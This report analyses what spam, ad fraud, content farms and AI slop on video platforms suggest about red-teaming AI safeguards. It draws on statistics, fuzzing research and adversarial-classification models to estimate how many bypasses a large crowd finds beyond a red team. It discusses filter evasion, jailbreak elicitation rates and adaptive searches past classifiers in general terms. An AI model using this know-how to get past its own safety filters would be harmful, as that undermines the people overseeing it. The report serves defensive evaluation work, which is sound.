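# Many Independent Actors Against One Filter: What Spam, Search Manipulation, Ad Fraud and Content Farms Show About Testing AI Safeguards

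## One filter and many people who profit from passing it

Online services that receive more material than their staff could review depend on filters. In this report, a filter is an automated classifier that allows, blocks or restricts each item or request. Email providers use filters to stop spam, search engines and advertising networks to stop manipulation and fraud, and video platforms to stop uploads that break their rules. AI developers use them to keep their models from answering dangerous requests. Some people gain when disallowed material gets past any such filter, and they keep trying to get it through. Before release, an AI developer will usually have a limited group of people or programs try to defeat a safeguard, which is called red-teaming. It is an open question how much developers can learn from such a test about what a far larger outside population will find, and older filters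 provide a good deal of evidence on it.

YouTube's automated systems scan each video when someone tries to publish it. According to its Transparency Report, YouTube removed 9.46 million videos for breaking its rules in a single quarter, and automated flagging first detected 9.13 million of them. It also closed 4.8 million channels, 87% of them for spam, scams or misleading content, which removed another 54 million videos. More than half of the 9.46 million videos had no views when YouTube removed them, but about 1.3%, or some 120,000 videos, had more than 10,000 views each.

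The channel owners are on the other side of the filter. One of them, a student named Garilao, told MPR News (2025) that he thinks up random stories he finds funny, then spends an hour or two turning each one into a video with AI tools. In his best month he made $9,000, more than a year's pay in the entry-level jobs he expects to find when he graduates. Tang and Wikström, communication researchers at QUT in Australia, interviewed a man they call Xiaonan, who runs six TikTok accounts with over 100,000 followers each and earned more than $5,500 from TikTok in one July. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) describes creators who mass-produce material in the hope that a few pieces will catch on and make money. According to the journalist Max Read, cited in The Decoder, most producers of this material, popularly called AI slop, live in middle-income countries such as India, Kenya and Brazil,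 where a channel can earn more than the median wage.

Each of these people is an actor, meaning a person or business that submits items and gains when they pass. Each upload is an attempt. A bypass is a disallowed item that the filter lets through, or the technique that gets it through. Much AI slop is not a bypass, because it breaks no rule. TikTok, for instance, bans misleading content that may cause significant harm, which does not cover a cartoon of a dancing pet. There are also several gates to pass. YouTube may leave a borderline video up but withhold advertising money and keep it out of the suggested videos. So an owner who "tries things until something works" is often looking for whatever the site will tolerate, recommend and pay for, and only some of what they find is a bypass.

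### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A typical filter gives each item a score that estimates how likely it is to break the rules, and the system blocks whatever scores above a threshold the operator picks. The scores of harmless and harmful items overlap, so no threshold cleanly separates them. For example, a documentary about a terrorist group and a recruitment film for the same group may share half their footage. A harmless item that scores above the threshold is a false positive, and a harmful one that scores below it is a missed violation. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also blocks more harmless items, and raising it does the reverse. A better classifier can reduce both errors, but with a given classifier the operator can only trade one for the other.

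*Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse*, by Mathur, Liu and colleagues at Google, describes a filter they built for AI-made channels on a video platform. The team measured precision, the share of flagged channels that actually break the rules, and recall, the share of rule-breaking channels that the filter finds. They reported that automatic enforcement had 95% precision and 83% recall for channels of machine-read stories. For AI-made sexual material, precision was also 95%, but recall was only 68%. If there were 1,000 rule-breaking channels of each kind, the filter would catch 830 of the story channels and miss 170, and it would wrongly flag about 44 harmless channels in the process. It would miss 320 of the sexual channels.

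Some of those misses still go to human reviewers, who handle ambiguous cases, because the system automatically approves only channels that look safe enough. Automatic approval also makes errors. In a category the team labels shock and gore, under child safety, just 72% of automatic approvals in the test were correct. (That share depends on how many bad channels were in the test data, and it would be higher on live traffic, where most channels are presumably fine.) Mathur and colleagues set the enforcement threshold high to avoid censoring legitimate creators who use AI tools. They also observe that malicious actors keep modifying their output to stay just under it.

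An operator can also make its filter stricter, as YouTube did in 2020 when the pandemic cut its supply of human reviewers. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that the company could either remove only what the remaining staff could check, or let automated systems remove more and accept more mistakes. It chose the second option. Removals more than doubled from one quarter to the next, and removals for violent extremism and child safety more than tripled. Appeals doubled as well, and the share that succeeded rose from 25% to 50%, so reinstated videos must have roughly quadrupled. Wrongful removals fairly clearly increased, but the 50% figure can't be applied to all removals, because owners appealed against fewer than 3% of them and people with a good case are probably more likely to appeal.

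On a large platform, even a tiny error rate can affect many users. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items that people post on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. Since 0.1% of 100 billion is 100 million, wrongful removals could still number in the tens of millions or more. After YouTube closed 16 channels with 4.7 billion views between them, Constantin (2026), in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*, reported complaints from people who make their own videos without showing their faces and felt that the crackdown was penalising them too. An operator who wants to keep such users has to set the threshold for removal high enough to spare them, and the actors look for material that falls below it.

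### Searching from the outside

The actors cannot see the filter's score or how it works, so they have to use black-box search, which means looking for inputs that succeed by observing only the outcomes. This search depends on feedback, which is any sign of whether an attempt passed.

YouTube gives uploaders quite a lot of feedback, largely out of fairness. When it removes a video, it notifies the owner by email and in the channel's settings, and usually offers an appeal to a human reviewer. A strike also comes with the reason for the removal. The first violation brings a warning, the next brings a strike and a week without posting, and three strikes within 90 days end the channel. These penalties are a weaker deterrent to careless trial and error because channels are easy to replace. A Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Making Cash Off 'AI Slop'* found that creators easily open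 new accounts, or have their AI tools produce videos similar to the banned ones.

A filter should be best at catching videos that resemble ones already removed. YouTube's statement on disinfocode.eu describes using machine learning to find such content, even before anyone views it. An actor is therefore more likely to get through with a video that differs somewhat from a banned one than with a close copy. Outsiders can only find out how different it must be by trying.

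Success also gives feedback, and many people besides the person who made the attempt can learn from it. 404 Media's *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From* opens with an Indian influencer, Gyan Abhishek, showing his viewers Facebook pages that earn money. He stops at an AI-generated picture of a man being eaten by bugs, notes that it got 700 likes within two to four hours, and estimates that the owner made $100 from it. (At the rate he quotes, $100 per 1,000 likes, it would be $70.) Then he offers to show how to make such pictures. His viewers have learned the result of someone else's experiment without risking their own accounts. This is imitation, which means copying and varying what has visibly worked for others, without any agreement between the people involved.

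### No common plan and no fixed target

"Uncoordinated" here means that the actors have no common plan and nobody assigns their work, though they can see and copy one another. *YouTube cracks down on 'ghost creators'* (Tani and Massara, 2026) describes a contrasting case, in which human performers read scripts while posing as independent political commentators. After Semafor exposed the network, YouTube closed the 13 channels named in Semafor's article and seven related ones. A network under one management counts as one actor, however many people appear on its channels. So does a person who runs several dozen accounts for viewers in different countries, a practice that Tang and Wikström's interviewees call an "account matrix".

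Some cases fall between coordinated and uncoordinated. Xiaonan sells access to a chat group where he shares his best prompts and headlines, along with tips on avoiding the platforms' rules. 404 Media's *Inside the World of TikTok Spammers* describes an industry that sells templates, editing tools and "metas", meaning strategies currently thought to work, to thousands of customers. These sellers spread methods but don't direct their customers, so the customers count here as uncoordinated, though what they try will be less varied than if each had started from nothing.

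Acting independently may also help people avoid detection. Mathur and colleagues' filter first looks for clusters of accounts that seem to have one controller, partly to protect individuals who are only experimenting. *The Synthetic Gap*, by Mathur, Zhao and colleagues, describes a companion system that looks for signs such as identical operating systems and uploads within the same few seconds. A hundred strangers who took the same course would show few of these signs, although accounts that use the same generation script could still end up in one cluster.

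The search also has no fixed target, because any item that passes the filter and makes money will do. 404 Media's *AI Slop Is a Brute Force Attack on the Algorithms* compares slop to guessing a PIN by trying 0000, then 0001, and so on. The comparison captures the actors' persistence but understates their advantage. Only one of a four-digit PIN's 10,000 possible values is right, whereas someone making videos for money doesn't need any particular video to succeed. If videos of men being eaten by bugs stop earning, they can switch to videos of mushroom-shaped houses. AI safeguards will face both kinds of search, since a person who wants one specific forbidden answer has a fixed target, while a person who sells bypasses can sell any that work.

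### A red team by the same measures

A laboratory's red team may be a handful of specialists or a few hundred invited outsiders. They work for days or weeks, occasionally months. The developer defines success, often as getting answers to a list of forbidden questions or finding a universal jailbreak, one technique that gets an AI model to answer a whole class of forbidden requests. Red teamers earn a salary or a fee, or a bounty for each qualifying weakness. They may learn more from a failed attempt than any member of the public would, because the developer can show them scores or explain how the safeguard works.

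| | Laboratory red team | Open population |
|---|---|---|
| People | A handful to a few hundred, chosen for skill | Thousands or more, self-selected, many of them amateurs |
| Time | Days to months | As long as it pays |
| Target | Fixed by the developer | Anything that passes and pays |
| Reward | Salary, fee or bounty | Views, advertising money, sales |
| Feedback | Result of every attempt, sometimes the score | Notices, view counts, payments, other people's visible success |
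| Cost of a failed attempt | Working time | Working time, perhaps a strike or the account |
| End | A date on the calendar | None |

The red team should do better per hour of work than the independent actors trying to pass the filter, because it has more skill, better information and no accounts to lose. But there are more of those actors, and they have more time and a wider choice of targets.

### A distributed optimizer, or a crowd repeating itself

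The thesis to test is that a population of this sort acts as a distributed optimizer, meaning that it gets steadily better at passing the filter although nobody in it is in charge or even understands the filter. The mechanism resembles natural selection. Many people submit different things. The filter removes some, and the audience ignores most of the rest. A few get through and make money, other people notice, and the next round of attempts starts from those few. The population can improve this way without any individual being clever. If this is right, a red team that finds nothing in two weeks has tried only a small fraction of what the population will eventually try, and the developer will be too confident in the filter.

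The rival view is that the crowd is much weaker than its size suggests. Xiaonan told Tang and Wikström that many of his students are housewives, unemployed people and college students, so they are not a team of security researchers. They also repeat each other. A TikTok search for pets doing the "motorbike dance" brings up hundreds of videos, all made from the same AI template, and together they reveal little more about a filter's errors than one of them would. People doing this for side income also stop when the income stops. On this view, ten good specialists given a month will find most of what matters, and the crowd will then add only volume.

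*Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026) argues that the large platforms fund slop through their own payment programmes, and that creators who depend on visibility for their income may not be able to afford to refuse to join in. That would keep people looking for ways past the filter for years, but a platform could end much of this search by changing who gets paid. Fewer people may try to get past an AI model's safeguards to begin with, because nobody pays them per bypass the way YouTube pays creators per view.

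The earnings stories need some discounting too. Search Engine Journal's *YouTube's AI Slop Problem And How Marketers Can Compete* relays a count by the software company Kapwing, which found 278 channels of pure AI slop among 15,000 trending ones, with an estimated combined advertising revenue of $117 million a year, or about $420,000 each on average. But those channels were already successful enough to be trending. Garilao was doing well when a reporter found him, and Xiaonan sells courses, which gives him a strong reason to mention his income. None of these accounts includes the number of people who tried the same thing, earned nothing and gave up, and both views depend on that number.

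So the disagreement is about how many of the attempts differ, how long people keep trying when most attempts fail, and how far a successful method spreads before the operator closes it. A bypass's exposure time is the time from its first use to its closure, and a short one can make even a very productive search unprofitable. The answers affect how a developer should spend a testing budget. If the crowd mostly repeats itself, the money should go to better specialists. If it optimizes, a few more specialists will not help much, and the developer should test with more people for longer and plan for the bypasses that will still turn up after release.

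## What probability says about very large numbers of attempts

Suppose first that the crowd has no skill and learns nothing. Every attempt has the same small chance p of getting past the filter, and no attempt affects any other. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is one in a million, that chance is 63% after a million attempts, 95% after three million, and nearly 100% after ten million. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same numbers for a language model that receives a million queries a day. If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the model will produce one harmful answer a day on average.

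### What a clean test rules out

A developer doesn't know p and has to infer it from testing. If a red team makes 10,000 attempts and they all fail, p may be zero, or it may just be small enough for 10,000 attempts to have missed. The usual way to set an upper limit on p is to find the value above which n attempts would be unlikely to all fail. If "unlikely" means a chance of less than 5%, the limit is the p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so the limit is p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

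For 10,000 failed attempts, the limit is 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%. If outsiders then make 10 million attempts of the same kind, for example 100,000 people trying 100 times each, up to 3,000 could succeed without contradicting the test. The true number could also be zero, and the test can't show which. A somewhat larger test doesn't help much, because the red team would need 30 million failed attempts to get the limit down to one expected success in 10 million. That is three times as many attempts as the outsiders make.

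The formula assumes that the public's attempts are "of the same kind" as the red team's. The red team's failures are more reassuring than the formula implies if its members are more skilled than the public, and less reassuring if their attempts resemble one another. If the 10,000 attempts are variations on 500 strategies, and all variations on a strategy pass or fail together, the red team has made only 500 independent attempts, and the limit rises from 0.03% to 0.6%.

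### Forecasting from near misses

The rule of three uses only the fact that every attempt failed, not how close each came to succeeding. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) showed that near misses add a good deal of information. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a query that nearly always gets a refusal may still get a forbidden answer one time in a thousand. The team, most of whom work at the AI developer Anthropic, call this rate the query's elicitation probability. A developer can measure it even for queries that have never produced a forbidden answer.

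Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger set of queries will contain more extreme ones. Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. The highest probability in a test of 1,000 queries should be near Q(1,000), and the highest among 100,000 queries after release should be near Q(100,000). The developer can measure Q(1,000) directly but has to extrapolate to Q(100,000).

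To do this, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p and spreads out the very small probabilities. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, implies that the top ends of many distributions resemble that of the Gumbel distribution. If the scores follow that pattern, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to higher scores.

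In terms of the original probabilities, −log Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. In an invented example, the best query in 100 works one time in a million (10^−6) and the best in 1,000 works one time in 10,000 (10^−4), so the exponent shrinks by a third. Shrinking it by another third gives about 10^−2.7, or 1 in 460, for the best query in 10,000, and repeating the step gives about 1 in 60 for the best in 100,000. Testers could therefore see no successes at all and still have grounds to predict that, among many more queries, there is one that will work within an afternoon of repeated tries.

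The experiments used requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, and the team used small samples of them to forecast how bad the worst query would be in much larger samples. When the team used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all sample sizes, 72% were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If those two figures cover the same forecasts, the ones that missed must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous kind, because they make the model look safer than it is. This happened 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

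Most of these results concern the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little compute to calculate, rather than the probability of any useful answer. In a smaller experiment, the team sampled real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and in 75% of cases correctly predicted whether the worst query would work more than half the time.

The same paper also reports a test that bears on the choice between a few specialists and a large crowd. A red team could spend a fixed budget on many queries to a cheap model or on a tenth to a hundredth as many to a better one. Neither option won consistently, and the more frequent winner came out ahead in 54% of the 223 settings. The forecasts picked the winner 63% of the time, and 79% of the time when the two options differed by more than a factor of 100. So skill and volume can substitute for each other, at least between these two models, but how much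 volume it takes to replace skill depends on the case.

A filter that always gives the same item the same score has no elicitation probability, but its score could play a similar role. A developer could extrapolate from how close the ten nearest misses came to the threshold. The method's stated limits are harder to get around. The experiments covered increases of up to three orders of magnitude, the same ratio as going from 10,000 attempts to 10 million, but none involved anywhere near 10 million queries. The test queries and the later queries came from the same source. The simulated adversaries also didn't adapt, whereas real ones change their queries after seeing what the model does.

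Measuring an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 by brute force also takes tens of thousands of answers. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to reduce the number of answers needed by a factor of 10 to 20. They alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version of it, collect answers from that version, and weight each answer by how likely the original model would have been to give it. This requires access to the model's internals, which the developer has and outside actors usually don't.

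In their brute-force test, they put 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 tries per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For the most resistant model, Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. They also had another model reword each request 25 times, with none meant as a trick, and the chance of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude with the wording. In one case it went from less than one in a million to 19%. Ordinary people who each ask the same thing in their own words would therefore try a fair number of these variations without meaning to.

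Angell and colleagues then used 30% of these rewordings to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and the predictions matched the results well. But they split the rewordings at random, so most requests probably had versions in both groups. Predicting the response to a new request, or to a new kind of trick, would be harder. They also didn't test models that reason before answering or conversations of more than one turn.

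### Copies and untried strategies

The formulas so far treat every attempt as a separate draw, but the hundreds of dancing-pet videos made from one template are not separate draws. Suppose a filter gives near-identical items the same verdict, and each distinct strategy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a bypass. A crowd that uses 1,000 strategies then has about a 10% chance of finding at least one bypass, whether it makes 100,000 attempts or 10 million. Adding people doesn't raise that probability unless they bring new strategies. With 2,000 strategies it is 18%, and with 30,000 it is 95%.

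Repeating a query is more useful against a language model, because the model may refuse it 9,999 times and then answer it. But a fixed classifier in front of the model would remove much of that benefit, since it would block the query every time.

Software testers have measured what volume buys. In fuzzing, a program bombards another program with random inputs to make it crash. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, analysed more than four years of processor time spent on almost 300 open-source programs. Twice as many machines found the same bugs in half the time. Finding *additional* bugs within the same time was far more expensive, and each new one could require doubling the number of machines again. (Böhme and Falk rescaled the timings of existing runs and assumed that coordinating the machines costs nothing, so real costs would be higher.)

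The formula at the start of this section explains why. If weakness i turns up in a random attempt with probability p_i, the expected number of different weaknesses found in n attempts is the sum of 1 − (1 − p_i)^n over all weaknesses. The common ones are found early, and soon only rare ones remain. If each doubling of attempts adds about the same number of new weaknesses, going from 10,000 attempts to 10 million, which is roughly ten doublings, adds about ten times that number. The total therefore grows by far less than a factor of a thousand. However, the crowd finds any particular weakness a thousand times faster, which matters if the operator is slow to fix them.

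Finding something new takes less work when the attempts are varied. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* predicts that a dozen different fuzzers will find more good bugs in a month than a single fuzzer will in a year, using the same amount of machine time. The prediction comes from a mathematical model, not a trial, but it fits an observation in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species* (Brady, Anderson and Ball, 1999) that a second tester often quickly finds important bugs in software that the first tester could no longer break.

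A developer can estimate how much variety a test has missed by dividing the number of strategies that appeared exactly once by the total number of attempts. If a red team makes 10,000 attempts and 200 of its strategies appear only once, then about 2% of further attempts will use a strategy the red team never tried. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts how Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good invented this way to estimate the chance of an event that has never occurred before, while breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher during the Second World War.

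This works because the next attempt is in much the same position as each of the 10,000 already made. Of those, 200 used a strategy that appears in none of the other 9,999, so the next attempt has about a 2% chance of using a new one. At that rate, 10 million attempts by outsiders would include 200,000 with untested strategies, though many of those would repeat one another.

In *STADS* (2018), the computer scientist Marcel Böhme applied this Good-Turing estimate to software testing. He cites a proof that its mean squared error is below 1/n, which for 10,000 attempts means a typical error of less than one percentage point. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) adds that when no test has failed, the estimate is also an upper limit on the chance that the next test will fail, because a failure would be something new. In this example, the rule of three gives a much tighter limit, 0.03% instead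 of 2%. The Good-Turing estimate is more useful for judging whether the testers are running out of ideas, as they probably would be if their next 10,000 attempts contained only 20 one-off strategies.

The estimate applies only to further attempts by the same population. A few specialists are a narrow sample of the public, so they might have missed many strategies that other people would try. The estimate also depends on how finely someone sorts attempts into strategies, because broad categories leave few one-offs. It can also overstate the chance of seeing something new when attempts combine several strategies. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) explains that, in software testing, the expected number of new elements per test is an upper limit on the chance that a test contains anything new. If 40 attempts contained five one-off strategies each, the count of one-offs would still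 be 200, but only 0.4% of the attempts would have involved something new.

### Picking winners and copying them

Real actors drop what fails and repeat what works, so they don't keep drawing at random. The simplest form of such selection is to make n attempts and keep the best. AI researchers have studied this closely because they use it to improve language models, generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest score. They measure how far the selected answers differ from typical ones with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions, which is expressed in nats when calculated with natural logarithms.

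Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that picking the best of n produces a divergence of at most log n − (n − 1)/n. For 10,000 attempts, that is 9.21 − 1.00 = 8.21 nats. For 10 million, it is 16.12 − 1.00 = 15.12 nats. A thousand times as many attempts therefore buys less than twice as much selection. If the quality of attempts follows a bell curve, the top one in 10,000 lies about 3.7 standard deviations above the average and the top one in 10 million about 5.2. (The nats measure only how selective the process is. Whether the winner gets past the filter depends on where the threshold lies.)

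Beirami and colleagues showed that the true value can be far lower than the expression gives when there are few distinct outcomes, although earlier papers had treated the expression as exact. With two equally likely outcomes, the true value never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. By the same reasoning, the value for a crowd choosing among 100 equally popular templates can't exceed log 100, or 4.6 nats, even with 10 million attempts.

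Repeated rounds of imitation can do much better than a single large round. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) point out in *BOND*, a paper on training language models, that picking the best of N from a population that already consists of best-of-N winners is the same as picking the best of N² from the original population, and that M rounds are the same as picking the best of N^M. Suppose 100 people try something, and in each later round 100 people start from the level of the previous winners. Four rounds, with 400 attempts in total, then match a single round of 100 million attempts.

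| How people make the attempts | Attempts | Equivalent single round | Upper limit on selection (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round of 100, then 300 exact copies of the winner | 400 | 100 | 3.6 |
| One round of 400 | 400 | 400 | 5.0 |
| One round of 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 8.2 |
| One round of 10 million | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 15.1 |
| Four rounds of 100 with ideal imitation | 400 | 100,000,000 | 17.4 |

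The last row makes the very generous assumption that every attempt in a later round is a fresh draw from the whole range of things that could have won the round before. Someone starting from nothing would need 100 attempts to produce one such draw, so without a shortcut the four rounds would take 100 million attempts and save nothing. Sessa and colleagues' shortcut is to train a model to produce winning-quality answers at the first try. Human imitators would have to understand why the winner won, and then make new things that are equally good but different from it. A copy of the bug-eating picture with a different man in it is closer to the first row of the table than to the last. Most real imitation presumably falls somewhere between the two, but we can't work out where from the formula.

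The actors must also be able to rank their attempts. Views and payments let them rank whatever has passed, but a plain block notice makes all failures look alike. Until something gets through, the actors have nothing to imitate and must guess independently. Imitation should therefore speed up the spread and refinement of bypasses much more than the discovery of the first one, unless the filter or the operator reveals how close an attempt came. The filter must also stay the same from one round to the next. If the operator quickly closes a successful bypass, imitators will be copying something that no longer works.

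Where these conditions do hold, estimates from earlier attempts will be too optimistic. Many modern fuzzers keep inputs that reach new parts of a program and modify them, which is a mechanical kind of imitation. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that the standard estimators substantially understate the remaining risk in such a search, because the chance of hitting a given bug rises during the search. An engineer who relied on them might stop orders of magnitude too early. A developer who applied the Good-Turing estimate or the rule of three to a crowd that learns would have the same problem.

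### Finding weaknesses and fixing them

The operator can learn too, by fixing each weakness that is discovered. Brady and colleagues modelled this for large programs. A bug that a random test triggers with probability E survives t tests with probability e^(−Et). Testers soon remove the common bugs, and the very rare ones hardly ever cause a failure, so after t tests most of the remaining failures come from bugs that show up about once in t tests. If the program started with a wide enough spread of common and rare bugs, the total failure rate is then about k/t, where k is a constant that depends on the program's initial quality and the range of inputs tested.

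Testing improves reliability slowly. Halving the failure rate takes twice as much testing, and a program that should run for 10,000 hours between failures needs at least 10,000 hours of tests. The pattern first appeared in a study of bugs in IBM's mainframe operating systems, and Brady and colleagues argue that testers can't expect to do better.

Applied to a filter, the model predicts far more successful attempts if the developer stops fixing weaknesses after release. With k = 1, after 10,000 tests and with every discovered weakness fixed, about 1 attempt in 10,000 still gets through. If the developer stops fixing weaknesses at that point, another 10 million attempts will produce about 1,000 successes. If the developer instead fixes each weakness the first time anyone uses it, the success rate keeps falling as 1/t, and the expected total is about 7, or ln(10,000,000/10,000).

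Anderson, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, used the model to compare attackers with defenders. Suppose that hiding a system's workings makes every weakness λ times harder to find. If the workings are hidden from everyone from the start, testers find and fix fewer weaknesses, attackers are slower to find the ones that remain, and the two effects cancel out. If they are hidden only from outsiders, the failure rate outsiders see drops by a factor of λ. A red team that can see the filter's scores while the public can't would give the developer this kind of advantage. But Anderson reckons that a few dozen insiders with λ = 100 would soon matter less than tens of thousands of outside testers.

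He also gives an extreme case that favours the attacker. A system has a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours to find on average. An attacker needs only one, and will find it in about 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours, a thousand times as long as the attacker, will find about 1,000 bugs, so there is only a 0.1% chance that the attacker's bug is among them.

Whether a filter follows the k/t rule depends on the conditions Anderson lists in a later chapter, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*. There must be enough bugs for statistics to apply, the bugs must be independent, people must discover them at random, and someone must fix them at once. A filter for images or text probably meets the first condition, because the results on rewording suggest that language models have many weak points, with a very wide range of probabilities.

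Independence is more doubtful. A universal jailbreak opens a whole class of forbidden requests at once, so the number of successes could jump instead of declining smoothly. Anderson describes something similar in the processors that banks use to protect cash-machine PINs. They attracted little outside attention for some 20 years, until the first attacks appeared in late 2000. Many more soon followed, and the technology became largely ineffective. A red team testing those processors in the 1990s might have projected a low and falling failure rate with some confidence.

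The people attacking a filter also don't search at random. Anderson observes that evaluators paid by the vendor are often much worse at finding flaws than the people who attack a product after release. When Sky encrypted the channel that showed *Star Trek* in the early 1990s, students in Germany lost legal access to the series and worked hard to break the encryption. In the model, more and better-motivated attackers make t grow faster, which eventually helps the operator if each discovery leads to a fix.

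A filter differs most from ordinary software on that last condition. Customers whose computers crash have a reason to tell the manufacturer, and even so, IBM typically fixed a bug only the eighth time someone reported it. An actor with a working bypass has a reason to keep it secret, so the operator may not hear of it until imitators have made it conspicuous. Blocking the bypass with a stricter threshold produces more false positives, and retraining a classifier to catch one pattern may open gaps elsewhere. Each new version also introduces new weaknesses. Anderson expects recently added code to cause most of the failures in a mature program, and a filter that protects a frequently updated AI model may never go long enough between updates for k/t to settle.

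## What economic models say about who tries and when they stop

The probability models take the number of attempts as given. But people choose whether to make each attempt, and those who do it for money continue only while it pays. If an item passes the filter with probability p, earns V when it passes and costs c to make, then an attempt pays on average when p × V > c, so the break-even pass rate is c/V.

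Suppose a video costs $5 to make and earns $300 if it passes the filter. The maker breaks even if about 1.7% of videos pass (5/300). If AI tools cut the cost to 50 cents, the break-even rate falls to about 0.17%. If the filter lets through 1% of the maker's videos, each success takes 100 videos on average. At $5 a video, that is $500 to earn $300, so a sensible person would stop. With AI tools, the same 100 videos cost $50, so the person keeps going even though the filter is as good as before.

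Cheaper attempts also delay the point at which people give up. Like the developer, outsiders have to judge p from failed attempts. By the rule of three, 180 failures in a row are reasonable evidence that p is below 1.7%, and 1,800 are reasonable evidence that it is below 0.17%. The 180 attempts cost $900 at $5 each, and the 1,800 cost the same at $0.50 each. An actor willing to lose $900 will therefore make ten times as many attempts at the lower price before quitting.

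Competition can push the break-even rate back up. If a flood of cheap videos cuts the earnings from $300 to $30, the rate for a 50-cent video returns to 1.7%. Penalties also matter more as production gets cheaper. Suppose each failure carries a 10% chance of losing an account worth $20, an average loss of $2. The break-even rate then rises from 1.7% to 2.3% for the $5 video, but from 0.17% to 0.83% for the 50-cent video, because the average loss is four times what that video costs to make.

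Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, apply similar reasoning to attacks on computers. An attack is worth the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding and developing it. Attacking a program with 10,000 users is cheaper than attacking one with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper, so criminals have concentrated on popular software. Carlini and colleagues argue that language models will make less popular programs worth attacking too, even if the models are no better than human experts and not very reliable. If 10% of attempts fail because the model imagined a flaw, the attacker loses only about 10% of the value. By the same logic, a filter bypass that works for only a few kinds of item may become worth looking for.

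### When the actors know the filter

The early formal models assumed that the actors had full information. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats spam filtering as a game in which each side knows the other's costs and gains, and the spammer also knows how the filter scores every word. The spammer looks for the cheapest changes that would get an email through, and makes them only if they cost less than getting through is worth. This is the entry condition again, with the cost of disguise in place of the cost of production.

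The team tested this on 481 spam emails and 2,412 legitimate ones. An ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam emails. When simulated spammers could change up to 20 words in each email, the filter missed all 481. A filter designed to account for such changes missed 93 and blocked no legitimate email. This result overstates how well the new filter works, though, because the simulated spammers were still changing their emails to get past the old one.

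When Dalvi and colleagues let the spammers and the filter keep adapting, the two never reached an equilibrium. Spammers used words that looked innocent, which made those words look suspicious in the next round. Spammers then dropped those words, which made them look innocent again, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels. The filter still did much better in every round than one that ignored the spammers' reactions.

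*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) sets out the order of moves more generally. The operator, called Jury, first publishes a filter. The actor, called Contestant, studies it and may then alter an item at a cost that both sides know. Passing is worth 1 and failing −1, so Contestant will alter a failing item if the change makes it pass and costs less than 2. Jury wants the altered item to get the verdict the original deserved, and can foresee the alteration and design the filter to allow for it.

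Their example is a school that uses the number of books in a child's home to predict success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that children from homes with at least 100 books do well, and that any family will buy up to 30 books to get a child in. The school should then require 130. Families with 100 books will buy 30 more, but families with 90 would need 40, so they won't try. The school admits the right children, but many deserving families have to buy books they don't need, and a deserving child can be rejected because the family hasn't heard about the rule. A filter made strict to allow for manipulation puts the same burden on harmless uploaders.

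The method works well when costs have a fairly simple structure, as the price of books does. For costs in general, Hardt and colleagues proved that even getting close to the best filter is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) still describes the problem as intractable. However, even rough knowledge of the costs can help. Hardt and colleagues tested their filter on 7,076 reviews from the Brazilian site Apontador, half of them spam. It beat a standard filter when simulated spammers did only a little gaming, even though the team had deliberately given it inaccurate costs.

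### When they have to work it out

Real operators rarely publish their filters. Hardt and colleagues doubt that secrecy is a lasting defence, because details leak and outsiders can learn a lot from the filter's decisions. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, worked out how many queries learning from those decisions takes. In their model, the actor has one item that passes and one that doesn't, knows roughly which features the filter uses, and sees only whether each test item passes. The actor needs to find an item that passes and is close to what it originally wanted to get through, which it can do without reconstructing the whole filter.

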